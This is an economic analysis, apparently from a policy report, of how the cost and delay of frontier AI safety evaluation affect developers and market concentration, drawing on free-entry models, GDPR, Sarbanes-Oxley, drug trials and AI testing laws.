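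Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a new model added only $1 billion a year to profit, a four-week delay would cost $77 million, about three times the testing bill.

The formula also assumes that the developer never recovers the earnings from the lost weeks, which is right if the next model replaces this one on a fixed date. If the next model is also four weeks late, this one still earns its full $10 billion, only later. At an assumed 10% a year, waiting for the money would cost about $77 million. The true cost is probably between $77 million and $770 million, but it could be higher if customers switch to a competitor during the wait and don't return.

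### When testing delays nothing

Testing costs no time if something else would have held up the release anyway. Before a launch, a developer also has to finish training the model for use, build it into products and secure enough processors to serve customers. If testing takes E weeks from the first version that is ready to test, and the slowest of the other jobs takes O weeks from the same date, then

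delay caused by testing = E − O if E is longer, and zero otherwise

Four weeks of testing adds no delay if it runs alongside five weeks of other work, and one week if the other work takes only three. An audit that examines the whole company once or twice a year, as METR's risk reports do, needn't delay any release, and building tests in advance needn't either.

Red-teaming is harder to fit in because it happens late in development. Late changes to the model cause a similar problem, since testers may have to repeat work. If red-teamers find a serious flaw in the fourth week, and fixing and retesting it takes two more, a release that needed five weeks of other work will be one week late, at a cost of $192 million. Charging all of that to evaluation would be misleading, because without the test the developer would have released the flawed model.

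Even an occasional delay can cost more than the tests. If one release in ten is four weeks late, a developer with a $10 billion annual margin loses an average of $77 million per release. Such a developer should be willing to spend much more on testing if the money saves time, for example by paying for a second team or running more tests in parallel. It also has a strong reason to limit how long outside testers have access.

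Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a commitment to host outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Hosting evaluators costs a few million dollars a year, while slowing down could cost billions.

### The burden on a small developer

The same tests take a much larger share of a smaller company's budget. A $25 million testing bill would be 12.5% of annual spending for a developer that spends $200 million a year, and 0.07% for OpenAI, which spent $34 billion in 2025. The smaller developer would spend about 5% of its budget on testing in the low case above, 22% in the central case and three quarters in the high case.

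A company that small would struggle to reach the frontier for other reasons. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as Z.ai or MiniMax. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research budget would have about $1.9 billion, and $25 million would be 1.3% of that. The 12.5% figure is therefore more relevant to a start-up trying to catch up than to most companies already at the frontier.

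A small developer can also spend less, especially if it has only one model and is some months behind the frontier. But it still needs a permanent evaluation team, and cutting that team would make it rely more on outside tests and judgements.

Delay costs a small developer less in lost sales. If its new model would add $50 million a year in margin, a four-week delay costs under $4 million, compared with the $25 million bill. The delay would cost as much as the bill if the model added $325 million a year. A start-up that can't raise more money until its model is out must also cover four weeks of running costs, or about $15 million if it spends $200 million a year. Even so, faster testing would help the largest developers most, while cheaper or shared tests would help the smallest most.

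## How many frontier developers can the market support once evaluation is paid for?

Paying for evaluation probably wouldn't reduce the number of frontier developers. In a standard economic model of five companies that each spend $10 billion a year to compete, an extra $100 million a year per company for evaluation lowers the number of companies the market can support by about 0.03. The model leaves a lot out, and the answer could change if evaluation caused long delays or a company was already close to failure. The rising cost of research has a much larger effect on the number of developers than the cost of evaluation.

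### The free-entry model

Free entry is the assumption that companies keep joining a market until one more would lose money. The simplest version for a market with few companies is the linear Cournot model, which Mankiw and Whinston (1986) use in *Free entry and social inefficiency*. Every company sells the same product and chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. The price is

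P = a − bQ

where Q is the total amount sold, a is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit. A company pays c to supply one more unit, plus a fixed cost of F a year however much it sells.

With N identical companies, each sells (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) units and earns (a − c)/(N + 1) on each unit. Multiplying the two and subtracting the fixed cost gives

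profit = (a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²) − F

Each newcomer lowers the price and takes some of the others' sales, so profit falls quickly as N rises. Companies stop joining when profit reaches zero, which happens when

N + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

If every company must also pay E a year for evaluation, F becomes F + E, and

new (N + 1) = old (N + 1) × √(F / (F + E))

Since a, b and c have dropped out, the effect depends only on the starting number of companies and the ratio of E to F. The table assumes that F is $10 billion a year, about half of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and that the market starts with exactly five companies.

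| Extra yearly cost per company | N + 1 | Companies the market supports |
|---|---|---|
| $43 million (central estimate of the evaluation bill) | 5.99 | 4.99 |
| $100 million | 5.97 | 4.97 |
| $151 million (high estimate) | 5.96 | 4.96 |
| $1 billion | 5.72 | 4.72 |
| $4.4 billion | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Reducing the number of companies from five to four would take an extra cost of 0.44F, or $4.4 billion, per company, about 100 times the central estimate. In general, going from N companies to N − 1 takes an extra cost per company of E = F × (2N + 1)/N². The required cost is lower when there are more companies, but with nine it would still be 23% of F, or $2.3 billion each.

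A market can't hold 4.97 companies, however. If the fifth company was only just breaking even, even a small bill would push it out. If the market had room for 5.5 companies, each of the five would be earning about $1.7 billion a year more than it needed to break even, and could easily pay $100 million. We don't know how close the weakest company is to breaking even, but a reasonable guess is that a $100 million bill has about a 3% chance of pushing it out. If it left, each of the remaining four would earn $14.4 billion before fixed costs instead of $10 billion, so a second company wouldn't follow.

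### Unequal costs, trust and delay

Real companies aren't identical, and the count depends most on the weakest one. In a hypothetical separate market of five small developers, each with fixed costs of $200 million a year, an evaluation bill of $88 million per company would be enough to remove one. That is well within the estimated range. The central estimate of $43 million would lower the number of developers the market supports from 5 to 4.4, and the high estimate would lower it to 3.5, though a small developer can often spend less. These companies aren't at the frontier, so losing one wouldn't change today's count, but it could leave one fewer company able to reach the frontier later.

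Evaluation may also bring in revenue. Customers who trust a tested model more may pay more for it, which raises a. To offset a $100 million bill when F is $10 billion, the gap between a and c has to grow by only 0.5%. A bank or hospital might well pay that much extra for a model with a credible audit. Competition needn't remove a developer's reason to invest, according to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of AI providers and the firms that buy from them. In its model, customers can switch to an open-weight alternative, but that option doesn't change how much is invested. The extra revenue still depends on customers being able to tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one, which heavy redaction makes difficult.

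Delaying releases could reduce the number of companies more than paying for the tests would. If each four-week delay costs a leading developer $77 million to $770 million, four late releases a year would cost it $0.3 billion to $3.1 billion. The market would support 4.9 companies at the lower cost and 4.2 at the higher cost, which is nearly enough to remove one company. A rule that delayed every company equally would probably cost less, because customers would have no faster competitor to switch to.

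Uncertainty also makes entry harder. Pindyck's *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry* shows that the full cost of entering a market, including risk, can be far larger than what a company pays upfront. An investor who doesn't know whether a new developer's model will pass its tests, or how long testing will take, may demand a higher return. But to remove one of the five companies, that risk would have to raise the effective cost of a $100 million bill to $4.4 billion.

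The assumption that companies leave when they lose money is also doubtful. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and is not about to leave. Investors may accept years of losses in the hope of large profits later, and a government might support a national champion for reasons largely unrelated to profit. A company that has already spent heavily may stay because it can't get the money back. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. That is consistent with sunk costs keeping companies in a market, though chemical plants and AI companies differ in many ways.

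How hard companies compete on price matters even more. In the Cournot model, prices stay above c and help pay for research. In the Bertrand model, companies selling identical products undercut one another until the price equals c. Nobody can then recover any fixed cost, so only one company survives, with or without evaluation. The frontier has several companies, which suggests that their products differ enough to protect some profit, or that investors are covering the losses. If it is mostly investors, the number of developers could fall sharply when they stop funding losses, and a model based on today's profits would be little help in predicting this.

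### Why a bigger market may not bring more companies

So far F has been a given, but AI companies decide for themselves how much to spend on research. The economist John Sutton built a theory of market structure around that choice and tested it on 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the algebra. When technology alone determines the cost of entry, the number of companies is

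N = √(S / ε)

where S is customers' total spending and ε is the cost of entry, which companies can't recover. This uses a slightly different demand curve from the one above, but the idea is the same. If the market grows fourfold, it supports twice as many companies.

That changes when a company can win customers by spending more on quality. Sutton called this an endogenous sunk cost, meaning one that companies choose. As the market grows, a better product becomes worth more, so each company raises its research spending and its rivals have to keep up. The number of companies then satisfies

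N + 1/N − 2 = (γ/2) × [1 − (ε − k/γ)/F]

where F is now a company's total sunk cost including research, k is the unit cost of research, and γ measures how quickly extra research stops paying off. In a very large market F is enormous, the last fraction shrinks towards zero, and the equation becomes

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

The number of companies the market can support doesn't depend on its size. If γ is 6.4, a value picked here because it gives five companies, the market still supports five after customers' spending doubles, and each company spends twice as much as before. With a fixed cost of entry, the same growth would make room for seven.

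Evaluation has little effect on the number of companies in this model, and the market would stay concentrated even without required testing. A fixed evaluation cost adds to ε, which matters less as research budgets grow. Starting from five companies with F at $10 billion, an extra $100 million lowers N by about 0.03, and by half as much once F has doubled. If the cost grew in proportion to research, it would act like a higher k, and its effect would also disappear in a large market.

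Evidence from other industries supports the theory. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compared restaurants with daily newspapers across American cities. Restaurants improve mainly by spending more on each meal, and larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, each with a small market share. Newspapers improve by spending on things like reporting, which cost the same however many copies they sell. Larger cities had better newspapers, but the market didn't split among more of them. *Innovation and Market Structure* (Marín and Siotis, 2007) found strong support for Sutton's predictions in the chemical industry, where a minimum level of concentration persisted only in markets with heavy research spending.

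AI models look more like newspapers than restaurants, since a developer pays for most of a model's quality before the first customer uses it. This favors a market with few developers, and the effect is stronger because the models are general-purpose. According to Sheldon, an industry with heavy research can still have many companies if its research splits into separate lines whose products don't replace one another. But a single AI model can write code, draft letters and answer medical questions, so a company that gets ahead can take customers in many fields at once.

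This kind of concentration isn't necessarily bad for customers. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) worked through a numerical example of Sutton's model and found that quality rose faster than price as the market grew, so buyers got more for their money even with fewer sellers. They measured benefit as quality divided by price and didn't include safety.

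### Korinek and Vipra on the AI market

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applies these ideas to AI most directly. Its first version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described significant barriers to entry for the most advanced models, when GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. Just over a year later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. Going by the scores, users would prefer the top model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra thought price competition was close to Bertrand. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

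Korinek and Vipra still expected strong pressure towards concentration. As the cost of a state-of-the-art model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer companies, but the market is growing too, and they couldn't tell which would grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems grew about threefold a year. In the Cournot model, if fixed costs triple and demand only doubles, N + 1 falls from 6 to 4.9, the same effect as a $5 billion evaluation bill. If demand quadruples instead, N + 1 rises to 6.9. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, well ahead of the growth in its computing spending. But that growth may have come partly at its rivals' expense, so it is weak evidence about the whole market.

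Korinek and Vipra identify several other causes of concentration:

- Chips: Nvidia controlled an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024.
- Data and staff: large technology companies own data that others can't use, and newcomers have to pay a premium to hire experienced researchers.
- Customers' habits: people tend to stay with the service they already use.
- Feedback: a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster.
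- Vertical integration: companies that own cloud services or popular software can favour their own models.

The feedback effect has probably become more important since 2024, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. If it lets the leader widen its lead, the number of developers could shrink no matter how cheap testing becomes. Korinek and Vipra also thought the risk-management and documentation rules in the European Union's AI Act might reduce competition by burdening smaller companies, though they gave no figure for that burden. They thought the Act's transparency rules, on the other hand, could help newcomers learn from established models.

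Later evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the market had remained highly concentrated through 2024 and attributed this to high upfront costs and economies of scale. OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue even when rival models were almost as good, so a concentrated market can coexist with close competition in capability. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counted three major companies selling businesses access to models as of spring 2026. Its main concern is that a company that supplies both a model and products built on it might give competing products worse access.

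*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that sales in the market for running language models have become more evenly spread among companies. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Dividing 10,000 by the index converts it to an equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which rose from 2.2 to 4.8. These figures describe sales and are little help in judging who could afford to build the next leading model.

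Open-weight models account for much of the price competition. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026). Such a model can hold down a closed developer's prices even if no customer switches, because customers can credibly threaten to. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that each major open release led closed competitors to cut prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found no visible sign that closed models were pulling further ahead of open ones, and reported evidence that American firms were moving work to Chinese models to save money.

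This makes open-weight developers hard to fit into a simple count. They add to the number of companies near the frontier, but they also reduce the profits that pay for research. In the Cournot model, if competition from open models cut the gap between a and c by 10%, N + 1 would fall from 6 to 5.4. Evaluation would have to cost each company $2.3 billion to have the same effect.

Closed developers seem to have kept some power over prices. *State of AI* (2026) analysed use of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That probably understates how much customers care about price, because expensive models are often better and the comparison doesn't separate price from quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's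 customers are unusually ready to switch and often use several providers. Large companies with negotiated contracts are not in the data, and they switch more slowly. Slow switching protects the profits of existing developers and makes it harder for new ones to win customers.

Established companies can also keep rivals out deliberately. In the model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a developer can deter a competitor by sharing less of its technology or by keeping its price low enough to make entry unprofitable. Sharing less is more profitable because the developer can still charge a monopoly price.

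### Can there be too many developers?

Even if evaluation did remove a company, the market might be no less efficient. Mankiw and Whinston showed that free entry can produce more companies than is best for customers and companies combined. They attribute this to the business-stealing effect. A newcomer counts all of its sales as a gain, even though many come from customers its rivals would have served anyway, and it pays the full fixed cost again.

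In their linear example, the efficient number of companies N* satisfies

(N* + 1)³ = (a − c)² / (bF)

while under free entry the same quantity equals (N + 1)². If the best number is three, seven companies enter. If five enter, as in the example above, the best number is about 2.3. The table shows the yearly gains for whole numbers of companies, with F still at $10 billion.

| Companies | Customers' gain ($ billion) | Companies' total profit ($ billion) | Combined gain ($ billion) |
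|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| 3 | 101 | 38 | 139 |
| 4 | 115 | 18 | 133 |
| 5 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

The combined gain to customers and shareholders is largest with two companies, but customers are $45 billion a year worse off than with five. Whether two companies are better than five depends on how much weight customers get relative to shareholders. The totals leave out any harm a dangerous model could do to people who neither buy nor sell it.

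The result depends on the products being identical. If customers value variety, a newcomer creates a benefit that it can't fully charge for, and Mankiw and Whinston found that free entry may then bring in too few companies. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) showed that free entry also brings in too few when a newcomer leads existing companies to produce more. AI models are close substitutes on many tasks, but they differ in price, openness and what they refuse to do, so the efficient number of developers is probably higher than two.

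Mankiw and Whinston suggest that a government could correct excessive entry with a tax, such as a licence fee. Evaluation would be a poor substitute. Reducing the number of companies from five to two would require charging each one more than $12.5 billion a year, nearly 300 times the central estimate of the evaluation bill. A government could also spend tax revenue on something else, whereas evaluation uses up staff time and computing power. If the two remaining companies each spent $12.5 billion on testing, the $25 billion cost would exceed the $15 billion gain from having fewer companies, so the testing would be worthwhile only if it made AI sufficiently safer.

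## Did compliance costs concentrate other industries?

Compliance costs have often burdened small companies more than large ones, but there is little evidence that they permanently reduced the number of large competitors. The market for web technology became more concentrated when the EU's data protection law took effect, but most of the increase disappeared within about six months. American audit rules account for only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. Medicines are a more worrying precedent, because proving that a drug is safe and effective can cost more than discovering it.

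### Data protection and web technology

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, each time appearing to be a visitor from France. They recorded which vendors supplied each site with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services.

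Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. Large vendors lost fewer customers than small ones, so the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration rose from 146 to 171, equivalent to going from 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. In advertising, the equivalent number of equal-sized vendors fell from 29 to 23.

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. The index fell by 6% among the other vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

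The vendors' own compliance costs may have had little to do with this concentration. It was websites that dropped vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because those had better products or seemed legally safer. So a rule can concentrate a market through customers' choices even if every supplier can afford to comply.

Johnson and colleagues compared the same sites before and after the deadline because they had no proper comparison group. Websites outside the EU also serve Europeans, and some changed their practices too. Three quarters of the drop came within a few days, so a coincidence is unlikely. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

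By December 2018 the index was back at 146, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. It isn't clear why the effect faded. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have decided it was safe to bring vendors back. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last.

### Did GDPR drive out a third of apps?

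*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The paper estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually be 32% lower as a result.

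The estimate that GDPR drove out a third of Google's apps is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. Apple's store, where the same law applied, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the deadline, and it had been shrinking at a similar rate before. If GDPR had caused Google's losses, Apple should have lost far more apps than it did.

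The fall in new apps is better supported. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps had also halved in Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But since GDPR applied to both stores, the comparison can't rule out a worldwide slowdown. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Those shares probably understate the effect, because the survey missed developers who had left the business.

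Janßen and colleagues counted apps, not companies, so their results don't show that the market became more concentrated. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps included some that would have become popular. Because nobody knows in advance which newcomers will succeed, a rule that discouraged AI start-ups might likewise stop one that would have reached the frontier.

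### Sarbanes-Oxley and the cost of being a listed company

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers of every listed company to assess the controls behind its financial reports. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also check that assessment.

Small companies pay far more for audits relative to their revenue. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Companies worth between $75 million and $250 million paid 56 cents, according to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, which draws on the same 2006 government study.

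The outside check of controls can't explain why the smallest companies paid so much, because most of them didn't have to buy it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

Following companies as they lose the exemption isolates the cost better. GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, did this for 98 companies between 2019 and 2023 in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared early, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. Allowing for changes in revenue, GAO estimated that losing the exemption raised fees by 19%. GAO warns that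 the sample doesn't represent all listed companies. Audit fees also leave out a company's own staff time. One biotechnology company expected to pay an extra $500,000 to its auditor and $400,000 in internal costs.

Exempt companies may also have weaker controls. GAO looked at 100 cases in which a company had to correct its published accounts. Among exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. The sample included only 56 exempt companies, so the gap could be due to chance. Exempt companies also tend to be younger and smaller, so they might make more mistakes even with the same audit.

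#### Did the rules drive companies off the stock market?

The number of listed American companies has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, according to Columbia Business School, and many people blame regulation. Fox News describes a RAND study from around 2006 that found higher costs had led more small companies to go private.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) reached a different conclusion with a longer run of data. Several rules apply only to companies whose publicly held shares are worth more than a set amount. Many companies clustered just below these thresholds, mostly by raising money through debt instead of shares. There would be no reason for this clustering if the rules were costless, and the more a company is willing to distort its finances to stay below a threshold, the more the rules must cost it. From this, Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated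 that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value over time.

That cost is substantial but explains little of the decline. Among 21,066 start-ups backed by venture capital, the chance of going public in a given year averaged 0.95% after 2000. Removing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised it only to 0.96%, partly because many of the start-ups were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the rules in the study would have raised it to 1.4%, which accounts for only 7.4% of the fall since before 2000. The rules had no significant effect on companies' decisions to leave the stock market. Ewens and colleagues think this is because companies pay much of the cost at the start and can't recover it by leaving.

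These findings are also only indirect evidence about competition, because a company that leaves the stock market can keep selling the same products to the same customers.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor, calculates that under an SEC proposal from May 2026, about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would by default no longer need the outside check. If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers could compare newly exempt companies with those that still have to pay for the check, which would be a much larger test than GAO's.

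### Why medium-sized companies can pay the most

Exemptions help explain why the burden of regulation doesn't simply shrink as companies grow. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the share of each company's wage bill spent on complying with regulations. They classified 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the results with staffing data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

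On the narrowest definition of compliance, the average company spent 1.34% of its wage bill on it. Companies with around 500 employees spent the highest share, 47% higher than the smallest companies' share and 18% higher than the largest companies'. If the smallest companies spent 1%, for example, those with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to companies losing exemptions as they grow, and the later fall to fixed costs. A large company can give the work to specialists and spread their salaries over more business. They found no sign that differences in how inspectors treat companies mattered much. The pattern held when they compared companies within the same industry and state, and even when they followed the same company as its size changed.

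The study is less informative about companies that never started. It doesn't separately measure the one-off cost a newcomer pays to learn the rules and set up a compliance system. It also leaves out spending on outside lawyers and auditors, though surveys suggest this spending is under 10% of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing.

### Medicines, where proof is most of the cost

Before selling a new medicine, an American company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. In 2016 the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated that drug companies spent an average of about $1.4 billion per approved medicine, including the cost of failures. Trials in people accounted for $965 million, or 69%. Only part of that is a cost of regulation, because companies would run some trials anyway to find out whether a drug works and to convince doctors.

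Costs on this scale could plausibly reduce the number of companies. Trebbi and colleagues cite 1990 research by Thomas that found FDA regulation had large negative effects on small drug companies. In the free-entry model, if trials made up 69% of the total cost of competing, a market that could support five companies without trials would support only two or three with them.

The drug industry still has many companies, partly because a cancer drug doesn't compete with an asthma drug. Small companies also often license a promising drug to a larger one that can pay for the final trials. General-purpose AI models do compete with one another, and a start-up that sold its model to a frontier developer wouldn't add to the number of frontier developers.

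### How auditing shrank to four large firms

Auditing can become concentrated too. In the 1980s, eight large accounting firms dominated the auditing of big companies. Two mergers in 1989 reduced them to six, and the merger of Price Waterhouse with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998 left five. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with destroying documents about its client Enron. That left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

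Sarbanes-Oxley didn't cause the concentration in auditing, because Andersen was already collapsing when Congress passed the act. The large firms had merged largely to serve clients that were expanding around the world. An auditor of a multinational needs offices in dozens of countries, and a small firm can't easily build that network for one client.

Large companies were left with few auditors to choose from. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that 82% of the large companies it surveyed felt they could choose from three firms at most. Companies often have fewer than four choices because an auditor can't check work it did as a consultant, so a bank that uses one of the Big Four for consulting may have to rule it out as an auditor. The bank also may not want to share an auditor with its closest rival.

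Having so few large audit firms also makes it harder to punish one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four firms to three.

AI auditing could become concentrated too. An auditor with several developers as clients can charge each of them less than a newcomer could. A developer that hires one firm to help build its tests would then have to find another to audit them. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created for accountants. Such a body could help keep standards up, but wouldn't by itself give developers more auditors to choose from.

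Auditors also have a financial interest in the rules. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that American accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC eases its audit rules. AI auditors may one day lobby for requirements that bring them work, whether or not those requirements make AI safer.

### Which cases carry over to frontier AI?

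The cases differ in how large the compliance cost is relative to the other costs of competing, whether a company pays it once a year or for each product, and whether small companies are exempt.

| Case | Size of the cost | Paid per company or per product | Are small companies exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Unmeasured, but probably large for a simple app | Both | Mostly not |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | About 4% of the median listed company's value, including related rules | Company | Yes, from the outside check |
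| Medicines | About 69% of research spending, part of which companies would spend anyway | Product | No |
| Frontier AI evaluation | 0.05% to 0.79% of OpenAI's 2025 research budget | Mostly company | Depends on the law |

Sarbanes-Oxley is the closest match for a yearly audit of an AI company. In both cases, an outsider examines the whole organisation, and the fee grows more slowly than the company. The effect on the number of large companies should therefore be small, as it was for the stock market. Exemptions could protect start-ups, but Trebbi and colleagues' results suggest that the burden would be heaviest just after a growing company lost its exemption. For an AI company, that might be when it is trying to catch up with the frontier.

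Audits can also become more expensive without any change in the rules. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours its auditor spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the auditor's fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The auditing standard had been the same since 2007. This increase may be unusual, since GAO found little change in fees across its sample between 2019 and 2023. If a frontier developer's audit costs grew in the same proportion, the central estimate of its total evaluation cost would rise by less than a fifth.

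The losses among apps are a poor guide to what would happen to companies already at the frontier. A person can build an app in their spare time, so even a modest legal bill may exceed what the app earns. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars before they have anything to sell. The app study is more relevant to the many small companies that adapt other developers' models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that rules for these companies could hold back innovation and burden small ones most. If each adapted model needed its own full set of tests, many of these companies would probably give up.

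The web technology study does apply to AI, because its finding doesn't depend on the supplier's compliance costs. Suppose a bank becomes liable for harm done by the AI model it uses. It may decide that a model from Google is easier to defend in court than an equally well-tested one from a start-up, just as websites kept Google's advertising platform. A credible audit could weaken that preference by letting the start-up prove that its model is safe. But if a shortage of auditors means that only well-known developers can get an audit, the preference would become stronger.

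Drug testing would be a good comparison only if AI testing became far more demanding. Even with 100 biology trials a year and 700 people in each, paying participants would cost about $260 million, or 1.4% of OpenAI's 2025 research budget. Drug trials take years, and delays could make AI testing resemble drug testing much sooner than spending on the tests would. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's margin, a one-year wait for approval could cost the developer up to $10 billion, about half of that research budget. The same wait would require a start-up that spends $200 million a year to raise another $200 million before it could sell anything.

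## How do laws and shared testing spread the cost among developers?

Lawmakers have put most of the duty to evaluate on the largest developers and have mostly let them decide what to test. Illinois is the only American state that will require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Sharing the cost of building tests would help small developers more than any partial exemption. If six developers split the cost of a $30 million test suite equally, each would pay $5 million, but a flaw in the suite would affect all six.

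### What the rules require

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, take effect in January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act covers more models, and its Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

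| Rule | Who is covered | Testing required | Must an outsider do it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Risk assessments under the developer's own published framework | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operated in New York | The same | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
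| Illinois S.B. 315 | The same as California | The same, with the framework due in 2028 | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Model evaluation, including red-teaming | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
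| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Evaluation of each serious risk | Usually, with exceptions | None of its own |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment | Yes, an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

Under the state laws, a framework is a developer's written policy for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The policy must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, and the developer must publish and follow it. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law names a specific test, which leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. A developer can therefore comply cheaply by writing a modest framework.

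The second and third state laws probably add little to the cost of complying with the first. A company can use one framework in all three states and follow the strictest rule where the laws differ. For example, New York and Illinois require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

The EU Code calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation, and the 20 business days the Code recommends for it, if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The first exception makes minor releases much cheaper. But a developer can use it only if it knows the earlier model well, which is easiest when it built that model itself, so the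 saving goes mainly to companies with many releases.

Small and medium-sized companies can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with evaluations, and the Code lets them comply in simpler ways. But the EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees, and few frontier developers are that small.

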